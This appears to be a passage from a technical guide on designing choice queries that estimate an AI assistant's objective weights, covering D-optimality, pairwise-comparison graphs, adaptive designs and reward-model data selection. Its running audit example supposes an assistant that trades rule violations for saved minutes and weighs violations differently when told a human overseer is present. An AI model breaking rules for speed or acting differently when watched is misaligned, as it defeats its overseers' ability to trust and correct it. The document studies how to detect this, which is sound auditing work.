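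Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, aims for optimal choice probabilities instead of balance. In her D-optimal designs, the observer sets all but one attribute by a standard plan, then adjusts the remaining one until the choice probabilities reach their optimal values. In a market study, price is a natural attribute to adjust. For the assistant, it is minutes, which can take almost any value, and the design with 7.1 and 0.9 minutes is a small example of the method.

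Hauser and Toubia also prove that, for two-option queries under the A-criterion, the best queries become more balanced as answers become more accurate. This is consistent with a fixed target probability, since the best utility gap for a single weight is 2.4 units of noise and so shrinks as the noise falls. At τ = 0.25, the faster plan in the best query saves only 1.2 minutes. The two plans are nearly equal in utility, but the assistant still picks the faster one 92 per cent of the time.

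### Queries with a dominant option

An option is dominant if it is at least as good as its rivals on every attribute. The first plan in query Q is dominant because it is faster and breaks no extra rule. The 4.8-minute version also has a dominant option. In *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020) point out that D-optimal designs for the logit model can include such queries, whose options differ in only one quantitative attribute, and they consider these designs unsuitable for many real studies.

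The logit rule uses one temperature for every query. It predicts that the assistant will take the slower plan 8 per cent of the time when the faster one saves 4.8 minutes and costs nothing extra. But *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) argues that people make fewer mistakes in such queries because they don't have to weigh one attribute against another. If the assistant were similar and took the faster plan 97 per cent of the time instead of 92, the observer would estimate its weight on minutes as 0.72 instead of 0.5.

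Pairs drawn at random often contain a dominant option. With three attributes at three levels each, 56 per cent of all possible pairs do, so ten random pairs have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of including none. Bliemer and colleagues therefore maximise the determinant over designs without dominant options. Their test for dominance requires knowing only the signs of the weights.

For a trained agent, however, the observer may want to check the signs of the weights. Query R, which offers an extra violation and no time saved, has a dominant option only if the assistant dislikes breaking rules. A sensible compromise is to estimate the weights from queries that force a trade-off, such as the pair with 7.1 and 0.9 minutes, and to ask a few queries like R separately to confirm the signs.

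Graßhoff and colleagues instead change the noise model so that each attribute contributes its own normal noise, which affects the choice only when the options differ on that attribute. The noise therefore grows with the number of attributes that differ. When all options are equally attractive, this growth exactly offsets the extra information from varying more attributes at once, so the observer loses no information by asking simpler queries.

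A field test by Toner and colleagues suggests that extreme queries can also make answers noisier. They asked staff at the University of Leeds to choose between parking permits that differed in cost, search time and walking time. In theory, their optimised queries should have roughly doubled the ratio of estimate to standard error for the two times, equivalent to roughly quadrupling the sample size. The ratio actually rose by 24 per cent for search time and 47 per cent for walking time. The estimated weights were about a third as large as those from a standard design, as expected if the temperature was higher. Toner and colleagues suspect that people found the unrounded numbers awkward or did not take the extreme options seriously. A language model may not react this way, but an observer can check by fitting the weights separately to moderate and extreme queries.

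### Comparing unrelated items

When each item has its own utility, the observer can choose only which items to compare and how often, because there is no attribute to adjust to reach a target probability. Each difference vector contains one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, so a comparison of items i and j adds λᵢⱼ to their two diagonal entries in the information matrix and subtracts it from their two off-diagonal entries, where λᵢⱼ is p(1 − p) for that pair. If each pair gets a share wᵢⱼ of the comparisons, the off-diagonal entry for i and j is −wᵢⱼλᵢⱼ, and the diagonal entry for i is the sum of wᵢⱼλᵢⱼ over all j.

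This matrix is a graph Laplacian. Its graph is the comparison graph from the rank test, with weight wᵢⱼλᵢⱼ on the line between i and j. Every row sums to zero, so the observer fixes one item's utility and deletes its row and column. Röttger and colleagues then use a theorem of Gustav Kirchhoff to write the determinant of the remaining matrix as a sum over all spanning trees, where each term is the product of the weights on the tree's lines. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects every item without a loop. For three items with line weights q₁₂, q₁₃ and q₂₃, the determinant is q₁₂q₁₃ + q₁₂q₂₃ + q₁₃q₂₃.

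The graph can also be treated as an electrical circuit in which each line is a resistor with resistance 1/(wᵢⱼλᵢⱼ). The variance of the estimated utility gap between two items is then the resistance between them divided by the number of answers. Variances add along a chain, and adding another route between two items reduces the variance of their estimated gap.

### Why the smallest optimal designs are chains

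To identify the utilities of m items, the observer must compare at least m − 1 different pairs, and if there are exactly m − 1, they must form a spanning tree. A D-optimal design with m − 1 pairs divides the queries equally among them. Kahle and colleagues prove that the tree in such a design must also be a path, in which no item appears in more than two pairs. Of the 16 spanning trees on four items, 12 are paths, and each is optimal for some utilities. The other four, which compare one item with each of the rest, are never optimal. The common practice of comparing every plan with a single baseline is therefore not D-optimal for any objective when there are four or more items.

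The equivalence theorem gives the utilities for which a path is best. Since each pair on the path has a share of 1/(m − 1), the resistance between items i and j is m − 1 times the sum of 1/λ along the path between them. The theorem requires that λᵢⱼ times this resistance be at most m − 1 for every pair, so

λᵢⱼ · (sum of 1/λ along the path from i to j) ≤ 1.

For a utility gap of x, 1/λ = 2 + 2 cosh x, where cosh x is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). Because 1/λ rises with the gap, the condition can hold only if the path lists the items in order of preference.

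Take three items with a gap of b between neighbours and 2b between the first and the third. The condition becomes

2(2 + 2 cosh b) ≤ 2 + 2 cosh 2b.

Since cosh 2b = 2 cosh² b − 1, the right-hand side is 4 cosh² b, and the condition simplifies to cosh² b − cosh b − 1 ≥ 0. The positive root is (1 + √5)/2, the golden ratio, so cosh b must be at least 1.618 and b at least 1.06. At that gap, the agent chooses the better of two neighbours 74 per cent of the time. For any larger gap, the best design never compares the first item with the third.

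For smaller gaps, the first-against-third comparison makes up (2r − s)/(4r − s) of the queries, where r is 1/λ for each neighbouring pair and s is 1/λ for the outer pair. The two neighbouring pairs split the rest equally.

| Gap between neighbours | P(better neighbour wins) | P(first beats third) | Share for first against third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 29% |
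| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 1.06 or more | at least 0.74 | at least 0.89 | 0% |

Kahle and colleagues credit Ulrike Graßhoff and Rainer Schwabe with completely solving the three-item case in 2008. The same threshold of 1.06 applies to any number of equally spaced items, because the condition is easier to satisfy for pairs further apart. Ten such items have 45 possible pairs, but the best design uses only nine.

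How much the choice of pairs matters depends on how far apart the utilities are. Kahle and colleagues studied four items with utilities in the proportion 0, 2, 4 and 5 as the overall spread grew. The best design dropped one of the six pairs when the top and bottom items were about 1.8 apart, a second at 2.6 and a third at 3.6. For very large spreads, only comparisons between items with neighbouring utilities remain informative, so asking about all six pairs equally often takes twice as many answers as the best design. The same reasoning gives a factor of m/2 for m items, or five for ten items.

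When the utilities are close together, comparing every pair equally often is almost as efficient as the optimal design. Röttger and colleagues examined 633 cricket matches between 13 teams in the Indian Premier League. At the estimated team strengths, a schedule in which every pair played equally often would have had a D-efficiency of 99 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the matches actually played.

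In an audit, a chain has the serious disadvantage that it cannot reveal when an agent has no consistent utilities. The chain has exactly as many pairs as unknown gaps, so the fitted utilities reproduce any set of mixed answers perfectly. Moving a small part of the budget to pairs outside the chain makes such an agent detectable and reduces precision only slightly.

### Computing a design

For most problems there is no formula, and the observer has to use a computer.

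To list candidate queries, the observer sets a range for each attribute and leaves out combinations that could not occur or that have an unwanted dominant option. The observer then calculates each candidate's information matrix at the assumed weights. In the running example, the candidates could be plans that break one more rule and save a whole number of minutes from 1 to 10.

A standard convex solver can then find the best shares, because the logarithm of the determinant is concave. With large sets of options, the list of possible queries becomes long. Ten items offered five at a time give 252 queries but only 45 pairs of items, so Röttger and colleagues shorten the search by solving an equivalent problem with one unknown per pair. On a laptop, they found the optimal information matrix in about 0.3 seconds and shares that produce it in another 49 seconds. Different designs can have the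 same optimal matrix, so the observer can choose the one that is easiest to run.

An exchange algorithm instead works with whole queries from the start. It draws a random list of the required length, replaces one query at a time with a candidate that raises the determinant, and stops when no replacement helps. Bliemer and colleagues use this approach because it can exclude dominant options by leaving them off the candidate list. It may stop at a list that could be improved only by changing several queries at once, so the observer should run it from several random starts.

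The observer then checks the design with the equivalence theorem, which requires d(z) to be at most k for every candidate. For the ten candidates above, the best design puts half the budget on 7 minutes and half on 1. Both have d(z) = 2, and the highest value among the others is 1.96, for 8 minutes, so the design passes. If a design fails, its D-efficiency is still at least k divided by the largest d(z). With two weights and a largest value of 2.1, the observer can stop searching, since a better design could gain at most 5 per cent.

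Finally, the observer rounds the shares to whole numbers of answers, which rarely matters. In a survey of 124 people about climate risks, Röttger and colleagues found that the rounded version of the optimal design had a D-efficiency of 99.997 per cent. Rounding the attributes is usually harmless too. The design with 7 minutes and 1 minute is 99.9 per cent as efficient as the one with 7.1 and 0.9.

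### When larger sets help

With more than two options, the information matrix is still a graph Laplacian. A query adds a line between every two of its options, with weight P(i)P(j). If all k options are equally attractive, each of the k(k − 1)/2 lines has weight 1/k², so the total weight is (k − 1)/(2k). This total is 0.25 for two options, 0.33 for three and 0.375 for four, and it is always below 0.5. When all the items have equal utility and the observer uses every possible set equally often, an answer to a three-option query therefore gives 1.33 times as much information as an answer to a pair, and larger queries always give less than twice as much.

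The best set size depends on which part of a query uses the most resources. If it is getting the answer, for example because the agent must then carry out the task it picked, larger sets are more efficient. If resource use is proportional to the number of options described, as with long plans in a language model's prompt, pairs are more efficient because they give 0.125 of information per option, compared with 0.111 for sets of three.

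Offering three options loses its advantage over offering two when one option is a clear favourite. If the agent picks one option 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, the weights add up to 0.09, less than half the weight of an evenly matched pair. Röttger and colleagues simulated choices among six items offered three at a time. Using all 20 possible sets equally was 99 per cent efficient when the utilities had a standard deviation of 0.5, but 54 per cent efficient at a standard deviation of 2, where the best designs used only about six of the sets.

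Larger sets are also more likely to include an option that another one matches or beats on every attribute. With three attributes at three levels, this happens in 89 per cent of possible three-option queries, compared with 56 per cent of pairs. Inference from larger sets relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is in the set. An observer who uses larger sets should keep the options distinct and similarly attractive, and should offer the agent some of the same options in pairs to test this assumption.

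## Choosing queries when the objective is unknown

The best query depends on the weights the observer is trying to learn, so a query designed for a wrong guess can yield little information. If the observer guesses that the assistant's weight on minutes is 0.5, the best query offers one plan that saves 4.8 more minutes than the other. If the weight is really 1.5, the assistant picks the faster plan 99.9 per cent of the time, and each answer carries only 0.017 units of information, about a tenth of the 0.18 from query Q, where the saving is 2 minutes. Even after 200 answers, there is an 86 per cent chance that the assistant has never picked the slower plan, in which case the weight has no finite estimate.

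### Pilot rounds

The observer can use some of the queries for a pilot round, estimate the weights, and design the remaining queries around that estimate. Because the pilot is designed without a good guess of the weights, its queries should vary in difficulty. Suppose the observer can collect 200 answers and uses 50 in the pilot, ten each at differences of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The standard error of the pilot estimate is then 0.16 if the true weight is 0.5 and 0.49 if it is 1.5.

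The second figure is poor but good enough for choosing queries. An observer who underestimates a weight of 1.5 by a full standard error offers 2.4 minutes next instead of the ideal 1.6, and still gets 76 per cent of the available information. After the remaining 150 answers, the standard error is 0.19, compared with 0.16 for an observer who knew the weight from the start. Putting the whole pilot on one query is riskier, because at 2.4 minutes an assistant with a weight of 1.5 gives 50 identical answers about a quarter of the time.

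Azari Soufiani and colleagues re-estimate the parameters after every answer. Their algorithm starts with randomly chosen data, finds the most probable parameters, calculates how much information the data provide about them, and picks the query that most improves the chosen criterion at those parameters. Each query consists of asking one person to rank all the options, and the algorithm picks the next person by attributes such as age. The estimate includes a prior, which keeps it finite when the first few answers agree.

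### Averages and worst cases

When a second round is impossible, for example because the observer has to submit all the queries at once, they can look for a query that does reasonably well across all plausible weights. The table assumes that the weight on minutes is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Efficiency is the information per answer divided by the most that any time difference could give at the true weight.

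| How the observer chooses | Minutes offered | Efficiency if the weight is 0.5 | Efficiency if the weight is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 0.5 | 4.8 | 100% | 9% |
| Assume 1.5 | 1.6 | 31% | 100% |
| Highest average information | 4.7 | 100% | 10% |
| Highest average log-information | 2.4 | 58% | 76% |
| Highest guaranteed efficiency | 2.64 | 66% | 66% |

Averaging the Fisher information over the prior barely helps, because the smaller weight dominates the average. An answer provides at most 1.76 units of information if the weight is 0.5, and at most 0.20 if it is 1.5. Averaging the logarithm of the information fixes this, because halving the information then counts equally at either weight. When there are several weights to infer, the observer averages the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix over the prior, which gives a Bayesian D-optimal design.

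A maximin design needs only a range of plausible weights, not their probabilities, and makes the worst result in that range as good as possible. The observer must again choose whether to compare information or efficiency. Maximising the lowest information gives a time difference of 1.6 minutes, which depends only on the largest weight because information is always lowest there. Maximising the lowest efficiency gives 2.64 minutes, which is at least 66 per cent efficient for any weight from 0.5 to 1.5, and no mixture of time differences can guarantee a higher efficiency across that range.

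The maximin guarantee depends heavily on the ends of the range of weights, which the observer usually finds least plausible. If the weight could be arbitrarily large, every query's efficiency could fall to almost zero and the criterion would be useless. A design based on a prior can instead neglect an unusual objective because the prior gives it so little probability. An auditor looking for unusual objectives therefore has some reason to prefer the maximin design.

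### Treating every option as equally likely

Another approach removes the choice probabilities from the calculation by replacing each one with its average over an uninformative prior. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* to learn a user's taste in images from choices among K pictures. The average is about 1/K, and it is exactly one half for two options and a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

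However, information depends on p(1 − p), and the average of p(1 − p) is below 0.25 even when p averages one half. With a prior standard deviation of 1 on the weight, the average for a 4-minute difference is only 0.09. The approximation therefore overrates extreme queries. If plans could differ by up to 12 minutes, an observer using it would choose a 12-minute difference, which gives a fifth of the information in the 4.8-minute query when the weight is 0.5. This error matters less when the options cannot differ much. Schacht and colleagues describe each prompt by a vector of fixed length, which limits the differences.

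When each item has its own utility, a design that ignores the choice probabilities is just a comparison graph, with each line weighted by its share of the queries. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the graph governs the error when the utilities could be anything within a fixed range. For d items and n answers, the expected squared error of maximum likelihood, summed over the items, is at most

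C · d / (λ₂n),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. It is zero if the graph splits into separate groups, and small if only a few comparisons hold the graph together. The constant C depends on the noise and on the range of utilities.

For ten items, λ₂ is 0.222 if the observer compares all pairs equally often, 0.111 if they compare one item with each of the others, and 0.011 for a chain. The bound is therefore 20 times higher for the chain than for all pairs. The actual difference in variance can be smaller. If all ten utilities are equal, the total variance for the chain is 3.7 times that for all pairs. But a D-optimal chain requires the items to be in order of preference, and an observer who knows nothing about the utilities cannot put them in that order.

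Shah and colleagues also prove that, once n is large enough, no combination of graph and estimator can bring the worst-case error below a constant times d²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often achieves this rate, so the best graph can improve on it only by a constant factor. But the constant C grows exponentially with the range of utilities, because an agent that always picks the better of two items reveals little about the gap between them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) adds that these bounds allow for the worst placement of items on the graph and are not sharp in general. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later raised the lower bounds for every graph.

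Two experiments have used designs of this kind. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) trains an agent on preferences between pairs of its own runs. The method collects a batch of pairs and repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of Σzzᵀ, which omits the factor p(1 − p). It stops asking when the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would give.

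Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with preferences generated from the task's own reward. Over 10 runs, the method matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. It needed fewer queries than two versions without the design step, one of which asked about all 150 pairs. But they did not try asking about a random subset of the pairs, so the reduction may partly reflect that 150 queries were more than the task required. They also cite a proof that in the worst case the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

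Schacht and colleagues compared their query design with random queries. The language model GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, picking one of four images to match a given style. After 50 training episodes of six choices each, the fitted weights predicted 60.4 per cent of held-out choices with designed queries and 51.1 per cent with random ones, averaged over ten styles. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Designed queries were better by 28 percentage points for cyberpunk images, but random queries were better for three styles, by 23 points for forest, 11 for landscape and 4 for noir.

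This comparison is weaker because the two methods appear to have faced different test questions. Schacht and colleagues collected 60 episodes for each combination of style and method and held out ten of those for testing. Designed queries offer more varied images, and choices among them may be easier to predict. Their simulations with a known objective avoid this problem because both methods predict choices between prompts built from a separate vocabulary. In those simulations, the design also learned the weights with fewer queries.

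### Expected information gain

Bayesian statisticians often choose the query that should reduce their uncertainty the most, measured by entropy. A Gaussian distribution over k weights with covariance matrix V has entropy

½ ln((2πe)ᵏ det V).

Let R be the inverse of the prior covariance. After data with Fisher information I, the posterior is roughly Gaussian with covariance (R + I)⁻¹, so the entropy falls by

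½ ln det(R + I) − ½ ln det R.

The observer cannot change the second term, so maximising the expected fall in entropy means maximising the average of ln det(R + I), which is Bayesian D-optimality. With a lot of data, R hardly matters and the criterion becomes the average of ln det I over the prior.

Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, apply the idea to tournaments. They pair players to maximise the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior moves from the prior. This expected divergence equals the expected fall in entropy. After each round they update their beliefs and pair the players again.

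The expected gain from a single answer is the entropy of the observer's prediction of that answer, minus the average entropy that would remain if the observer knew the weights. This expression is exact and needs no Gaussian approximation. A good query is one where the observer is unsure what the agent will pick, but could predict the choice confidently given any one of the plausible objectives. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) note in *Reviving The Classics* that an existing method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, uses this quantity, and that it leads to D-optimality when the posterior is Gaussian.

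The two criteria can disagree badly when the observer knows little. For example, multiplying query P by a hundred gives one option 400 more minutes and 100 more violations than the other. With a prior centred on the true weights and a standard deviation of 1 for each, the Gaussian formula gives 7.7 bits for one answer, but an answer to a two-option query can carry at most one bit. The formula overestimates because it uses p(1 − p) = 0.25 throughout, and that value holds only for weights that make the two options almost equally good.

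Local D-optimality and expected information gain can also rank queries differently. Suppose the observer's prior for the weight on minutes has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which leaves a 31 per cent chance that the assistant dislikes saving time. Under local D-optimality at 0.5, a 4.8-minute difference scores five times as high as a 12-minute one. Yet the exact expected gain is 0.58 bits for 4.8 minutes and 0.76 bits for 12, because one answer to the extreme query almost settles the sign of the weight. Once the observer knows the sign and has a rough idea of the size, a second extreme query would add little, and the two rankings begin to match.

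Even the exact information gain may be the wrong target, because it gives equal weight to every bit of information, whichever feature of the objective it concerns. Azari Soufiani and colleagues wanted to estimate the average ranking of options across a population, and D-optimality seemed a poor criterion for this in their simulations. They instead divided the estimated difference in utility between each pair of options by its standard error, and chose queries to maximise the smallest of these ratios.

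### What adaptive choice does to inference

When earlier answers determine later queries, the data are no longer independent, but maximum likelihood still works in the same way. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probability of each query given the earlier answers and the probability of each answer given its query. Only the answer probabilities depend on θ, so the likelihood peaks at the same θ as it would if the same queries had been fixed in advance. The Bayesian posterior is also unchanged.

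Using the answers to decide when to stop asking can bias the estimate. Suppose the observer asks Q ten times and stops if the assistant picks the faster plan at least seven times, but otherwise asks ten more times. If the true probability is 73.1 per cent, the recorded share averages 75.6 per cent over repeated studies. The average is too high because the observer keeps a high early share as it is but dilutes a low one with further answers. The standard errors from the information matrix do not account for this bias.

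Many confidence bounds assume a fixed design. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, rely on such a bound, so their main algorithm ends by repeating all the queries from its adaptive rounds and fitting the final weights only to the new answers. This roughly doubles the number of answers needed. The bound is also conservative. For a design with only P and Q, its 95 per cent interval extends 5.4 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 in the large-sample formula, and the bound does not apply until the observer has about 2,600 answers to Q.

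Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead use a confidence region that remains valid when the observer chooses queries adaptively, however many answers the observer collects. Its width grows with the square root of the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). That value is 4 if every choice is even and 405 if some log-odds may reach 6, which makes the region about ten times as wide. For an audit, the simplest option is often to explore adaptively, then collect fresh answers to a fixed list of queries and calculate the reported margins of error from those answers alone.

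If the observer chooses a batch by scoring each query separately and taking the highest scores, the batch may contain many near-duplicates. Uncertainty sampling, a popular rule that picks queries whose predicted probabilities are closest to one half, is especially prone to this. With estimated weights of (0.5, −2), its highest-ranked queries all offer 4 minutes per violation, so the batch fails the rank test. Using the determinant of the whole batch avoids this problem, because a duplicate adds less than a query in a new direction. Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation that scores each pair against the whole pool of candidates. This loses some of the protection, because two identical pairs get the same score and can both enter the batch.

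Early errors matter most when the observer drops a query. An observer who underestimates the assistant's weight on minutes will offer time differences that are too large, but a run of identical answers soon raises the estimate. If the observer instead drops a query as soon as four of its first five answers agree, no later answer can correct a mistake. The chance that the assistant picks the slower plan in at least four of five answers to Q is about 2 per cent, so an observer with 50 such queries would drop about one with the preference reversed. Choosing perhaps one query in ten at random gives the observer a chance to notice such mistakes.

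### Selection rules for reward models

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection rules on language-model data. They tested eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and responses from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They labeled the pairs with an existing reward model instead of human annotators.

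The reward model is a small neural network, so utility is not linear in its parameters and the information formula for weighted attributes does not apply directly. The method treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as attributes, calculates the information about the final layer's weights, and retrains the whole network after each batch. In each round, each rule selects a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates.

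Shen and colleagues measured how well each trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. Over five runs per setting, D-optimality and a version that also counts the information already collected performed best and gave more consistent results than the other rules. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

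One of the losing rules maximises the determinant of Σzzᵀ, which is D-optimality without the factor p(1 − p). Its poorer performance is fairly direct evidence that estimated choice probabilities are worth including, even when they come from a half-trained model. Two other losing rules use only the predicted utilities. Uncertainty sampling selects pairs of responses with similar predicted utilities, while a maximum-difference rule compares the responses with the highest and lowest. Each accounts for only one of the two factors in the information formula, or something close to it.

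The simulated annotator's preferences come from a single reward function. This may not be true of people or trained agents, so the results are limited evidence about them. The last-layer method also needs features that already capture what the agent cares about. If the last layer does not represent an attribute, the calculation treats varying that attribute as uninformative.

### When only the direction of each preference matters

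Developers often need a reward model only to identify the better of two responses, not to measure how much better it is. Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimality then waste queries, because both are designed to shrink the interval for every query's log-odds, regardless of where it lies. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide but already shows which option is preferred, while a narrow interval from −0.2 to 0.3 does not, because it includes zero.

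Their ideal design minimises the largest value, over all queries, of the standard error of the log-odds divided by the size of the log-odds. Since this depends on the unknown weights, they also propose a simple greedy rule. It asks the query with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated log-odds|,

which is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

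A stylised case shows how many answers the greedy rule can save. Suppose nine weights equal 1, a tenth equals 0.1, and each query tests one weight. The number of answers needed to settle a weight's sign grows roughly as one over the weight squared, so the tenth weight needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. A rule that equalises the widths asks all ten queries about equally often until it has settled the hardest, which takes about 10 × 100 = 1,000 times as many answers as settling a single weight of 1. The greedy rule stops asking each easy query once it has settled it, and needs only about 9 + 100 = 109 times as many. More generally, for d weights of which the smallest is ε, Zhao and Jun prove rates of d/ε² for the equalising rule and d + 1/ε² for the greedy rule, apart from logarithmic factors.

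Zhao and Jun's experiments on the Anthropic data used a frozen model with 2 billion parameters and fitted only a linear layer, in batches of 50 queries over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimality did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. D-optimality seems more likely to have slowed because it keeps measuring preferences whose direction is already clear than because it ignores the answers, as Zhao and Jun suggest. Their version does use the answers, through the estimated choice probabilities.

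The trained models also chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule again did better on average than all five alternatives. Its advantage over D-optimality was smaller than its advantage over some other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a simulation with 100 queries and 15 weights, the main algorithm had settled the signs of more weights than the alternatives after about 10,000 answers and again after about 20,000. Uncertainty sampling settled far fewer, because it mostly chose the 40 hardest queries, which were near-duplicates. The test favours the main algorithm somewhat, since it counts a sign as settled by much the same criterion that the algorithm optimises.

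An auditor who wants exchange rates should not use this approach. In the running example, the assistant is exactly indifferent in query P, so no number of answers will settle which plan it prefers. With only P and Q available, the greedy rule would determine the assistant's preference in Q and then use all its remaining queries on P. Its design would approach one that asks only P, which cannot separate the two weights. Zhao and Jun exclude exact ties from their theory, but a near-tie has almost the same effect.

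### When random selection is good enough

Random selection often does well once the observer has a sensible list of candidates, and it can beat a design optimized for the wrong weights. For example, suppose the list has ten queries, each offering a plan with one extra violation and from 1 to 10 more minutes saved. If the weights are 0.5 on minutes and −2 on violations, the best design splits the budget between the 1-minute and 7-minute queries, and choosing among the ten at random is 86 per cent as efficient. If the weight on minutes is actually 1.5, that design needs 2.2 times as many answers as random choice to reach the same determinant of the Fisher information matrix.

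Random selection is easier to justify when answers are easy to obtain, as in Wang and colleagues' study of language models. An observer may then prefer to ask more queries rather than optimise them. Optimisation is worthwhile when each answer is hard to obtain, for example because a person has to label it or the agent has to carry out a long task.

Random selection fails when the informative queries are rare. Suppose only one candidate query in a thousand changes whether a human overseer is watching while the assistant decides whether to break a rule. A random sample of 200 queries then has an 82 per cent chance of including none of these, in which case the observer learns nothing about how the assistant behaves when someone is watching. A D-optimal design with that attribute in the model has to include at least one such query, because the determinant of its Fisher information matrix would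 otherwise be zero.

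## Separating the objective from noise, beliefs and planning errors

The examples so far assumed a temperature of 1 and an agent that knows what each option leads to and makes only random errors. If these assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be wrong even when the queries are well chosen, and extra answers make it more precise without making it more accurate.

Temperature is the simplest case. As the first section showed, doubling the weights and the temperature together leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the observer can learn only the ratio θ/τ from choices. Better queries do not help, because the Fisher information matrix for τ and the two weights is singular for every design.

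The exchange rate and the order in which the assistant ranks plans are still identifiable, but strength of preference is not. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, warns that the scale exists even though it cannot be identified from the data, and that this matters when applying the fitted model in a specific context. For example, the assistant breaks a rule 82 per cent of the time when doing so saves 7 minutes. If it were given time to reason and its noise fell to a quarter of its current level, the same objective would lead it to break the rule 99.8 per cent of the time.

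### Comparing two agents or two settings

Suppose the observer asks queries P and Q 200 times each in three settings: a short prompt, a long prompt, and a short prompt that mentions a human overseer. The observer then fits the weights separately in each setting with τ = 1.

| Setting | Faster plan chosen in Q | Faster plan chosen in P | Weight on minutes | Weight on violations | Minutes per violation |
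|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 146 | 100 | 0.50 | −1.99 | 4 |
| Long prompt | 124 | 100 | 0.24 | −0.98 | 4 |
| Overseer mentioned | 146 | 54 | 0.50 | −2.98 | 6 |

A long prompt halves the weights on both violations and minutes, so the assistant still demands 4 minutes per violation. A doubling of the noise would explain the data as well as a halving of both weights. An auditor who looked only at the weight on violations might miss this and conclude that the prompt halves the assistant's dislike of breaking rules.

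Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a two-step test for such comparisons in 1993. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) gives the full procedure. The observer first fits each data set separately, then fits both together with one set of weights, multiplying the second set's difference vectors by an unknown scale μ. The test statistic is twice the resulting drop in log-likelihood. With k weights, the separate fits have 2k free parameters and the joint fit has k + 1, so the observer compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the first step finds no difference in the weights, the second step sets μ = 1, refits and tests the further drop with one degree of freedom.

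With two weights, the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84 in both steps. For the short and long prompts, the first statistic is 0 and the second is 5.5, so the weights are proportional but the scale differs. For the short prompts with and without an overseer, the first statistic is 17, so no change of scale can reconcile the two sets of answers. The second step is then meaningless, because the two settings have no common weights on which to compare scales. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe, likewise found that preferences differed between the countries, with a statistic of 44.47, and fitted each location separately.

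A non-significant result can also come from too little data. With half as many answers, the second statistic for the long prompt would be 2.8 and the observer would miss the change of scale. Jin and colleagues asked people in Beijing to choose between modes of transport, and found no significant difference in the weights between showing each mode's name as a heading and showing it as an ordinary attribute. In a further analysis of the same answers, headings slightly raised the amounts people were willing to pay.

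Even a clear difference in scale could reflect either a change in noise or a change in how much the agent cares about everything at stake. Analysts usually attribute it to noise. For example, *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* treats a fall in scale towards the end of a questionnaire as a sign of fatigue, which is plausible for people answering a long series of questions. But if a long prompt made the assistant care half as much about everything in the job, its choices would change in exactly the same way as if the noise had doubled.

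### Ways to fix the scale

One approach is to assume that some attribute has a known value, or at least the same value in both settings. If a saved minute is worth the same to the assistant with short and long prompts, the long prompt must have doubled the noise.

The result depends on which attribute the observer anchors on. In the overseer setting, an observer who anchors on minutes concludes that the noise has not changed and that the assistant minds violations 50 per cent more when someone may be watching. An observer who anchors on violations concludes that the noise has fallen by a third and that the assistant values saved time a third less. Both accounts fit the answers equally well, but an auditor would draw rather different conclusions from them.

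*Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* compared respondents in Scotland and Sweden. It used the purpose of the research as its anchor because the two countries' weights on it did not differ significantly in an ordinary logit fit. That reasoning is partly circular, since the ordinary fit assumes equal noise. Applied to the table above, it would select minutes as the anchor, but the estimated weights on minutes match only if the overseer is assumed not to have changed the noise. More complex models let both scale and preferences vary between respondents, but Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning by Stephane Hess and John Rose that these models may not separate the two either.

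Lotteries with stated probabilities measure strength of preference without relying on noise. Suppose three plans have utilities 0, 1 and 3. Direct choices by an agent that never errs reveal only the order of the plans. The observer can instead offer a choice between the middle plan for certain and a lottery that gives the best plan with probability p and the worst plan otherwise. The agent switches to the lottery when p passes 1/3, which places the middle plan's utility a third of the way from worst to best. The observer can then use the gap between best and worst as a unit, including for the noise of a less consistent agent. But doubling all the utilities and τ together still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparing two agents requires assuming that this gap matters equally to both.

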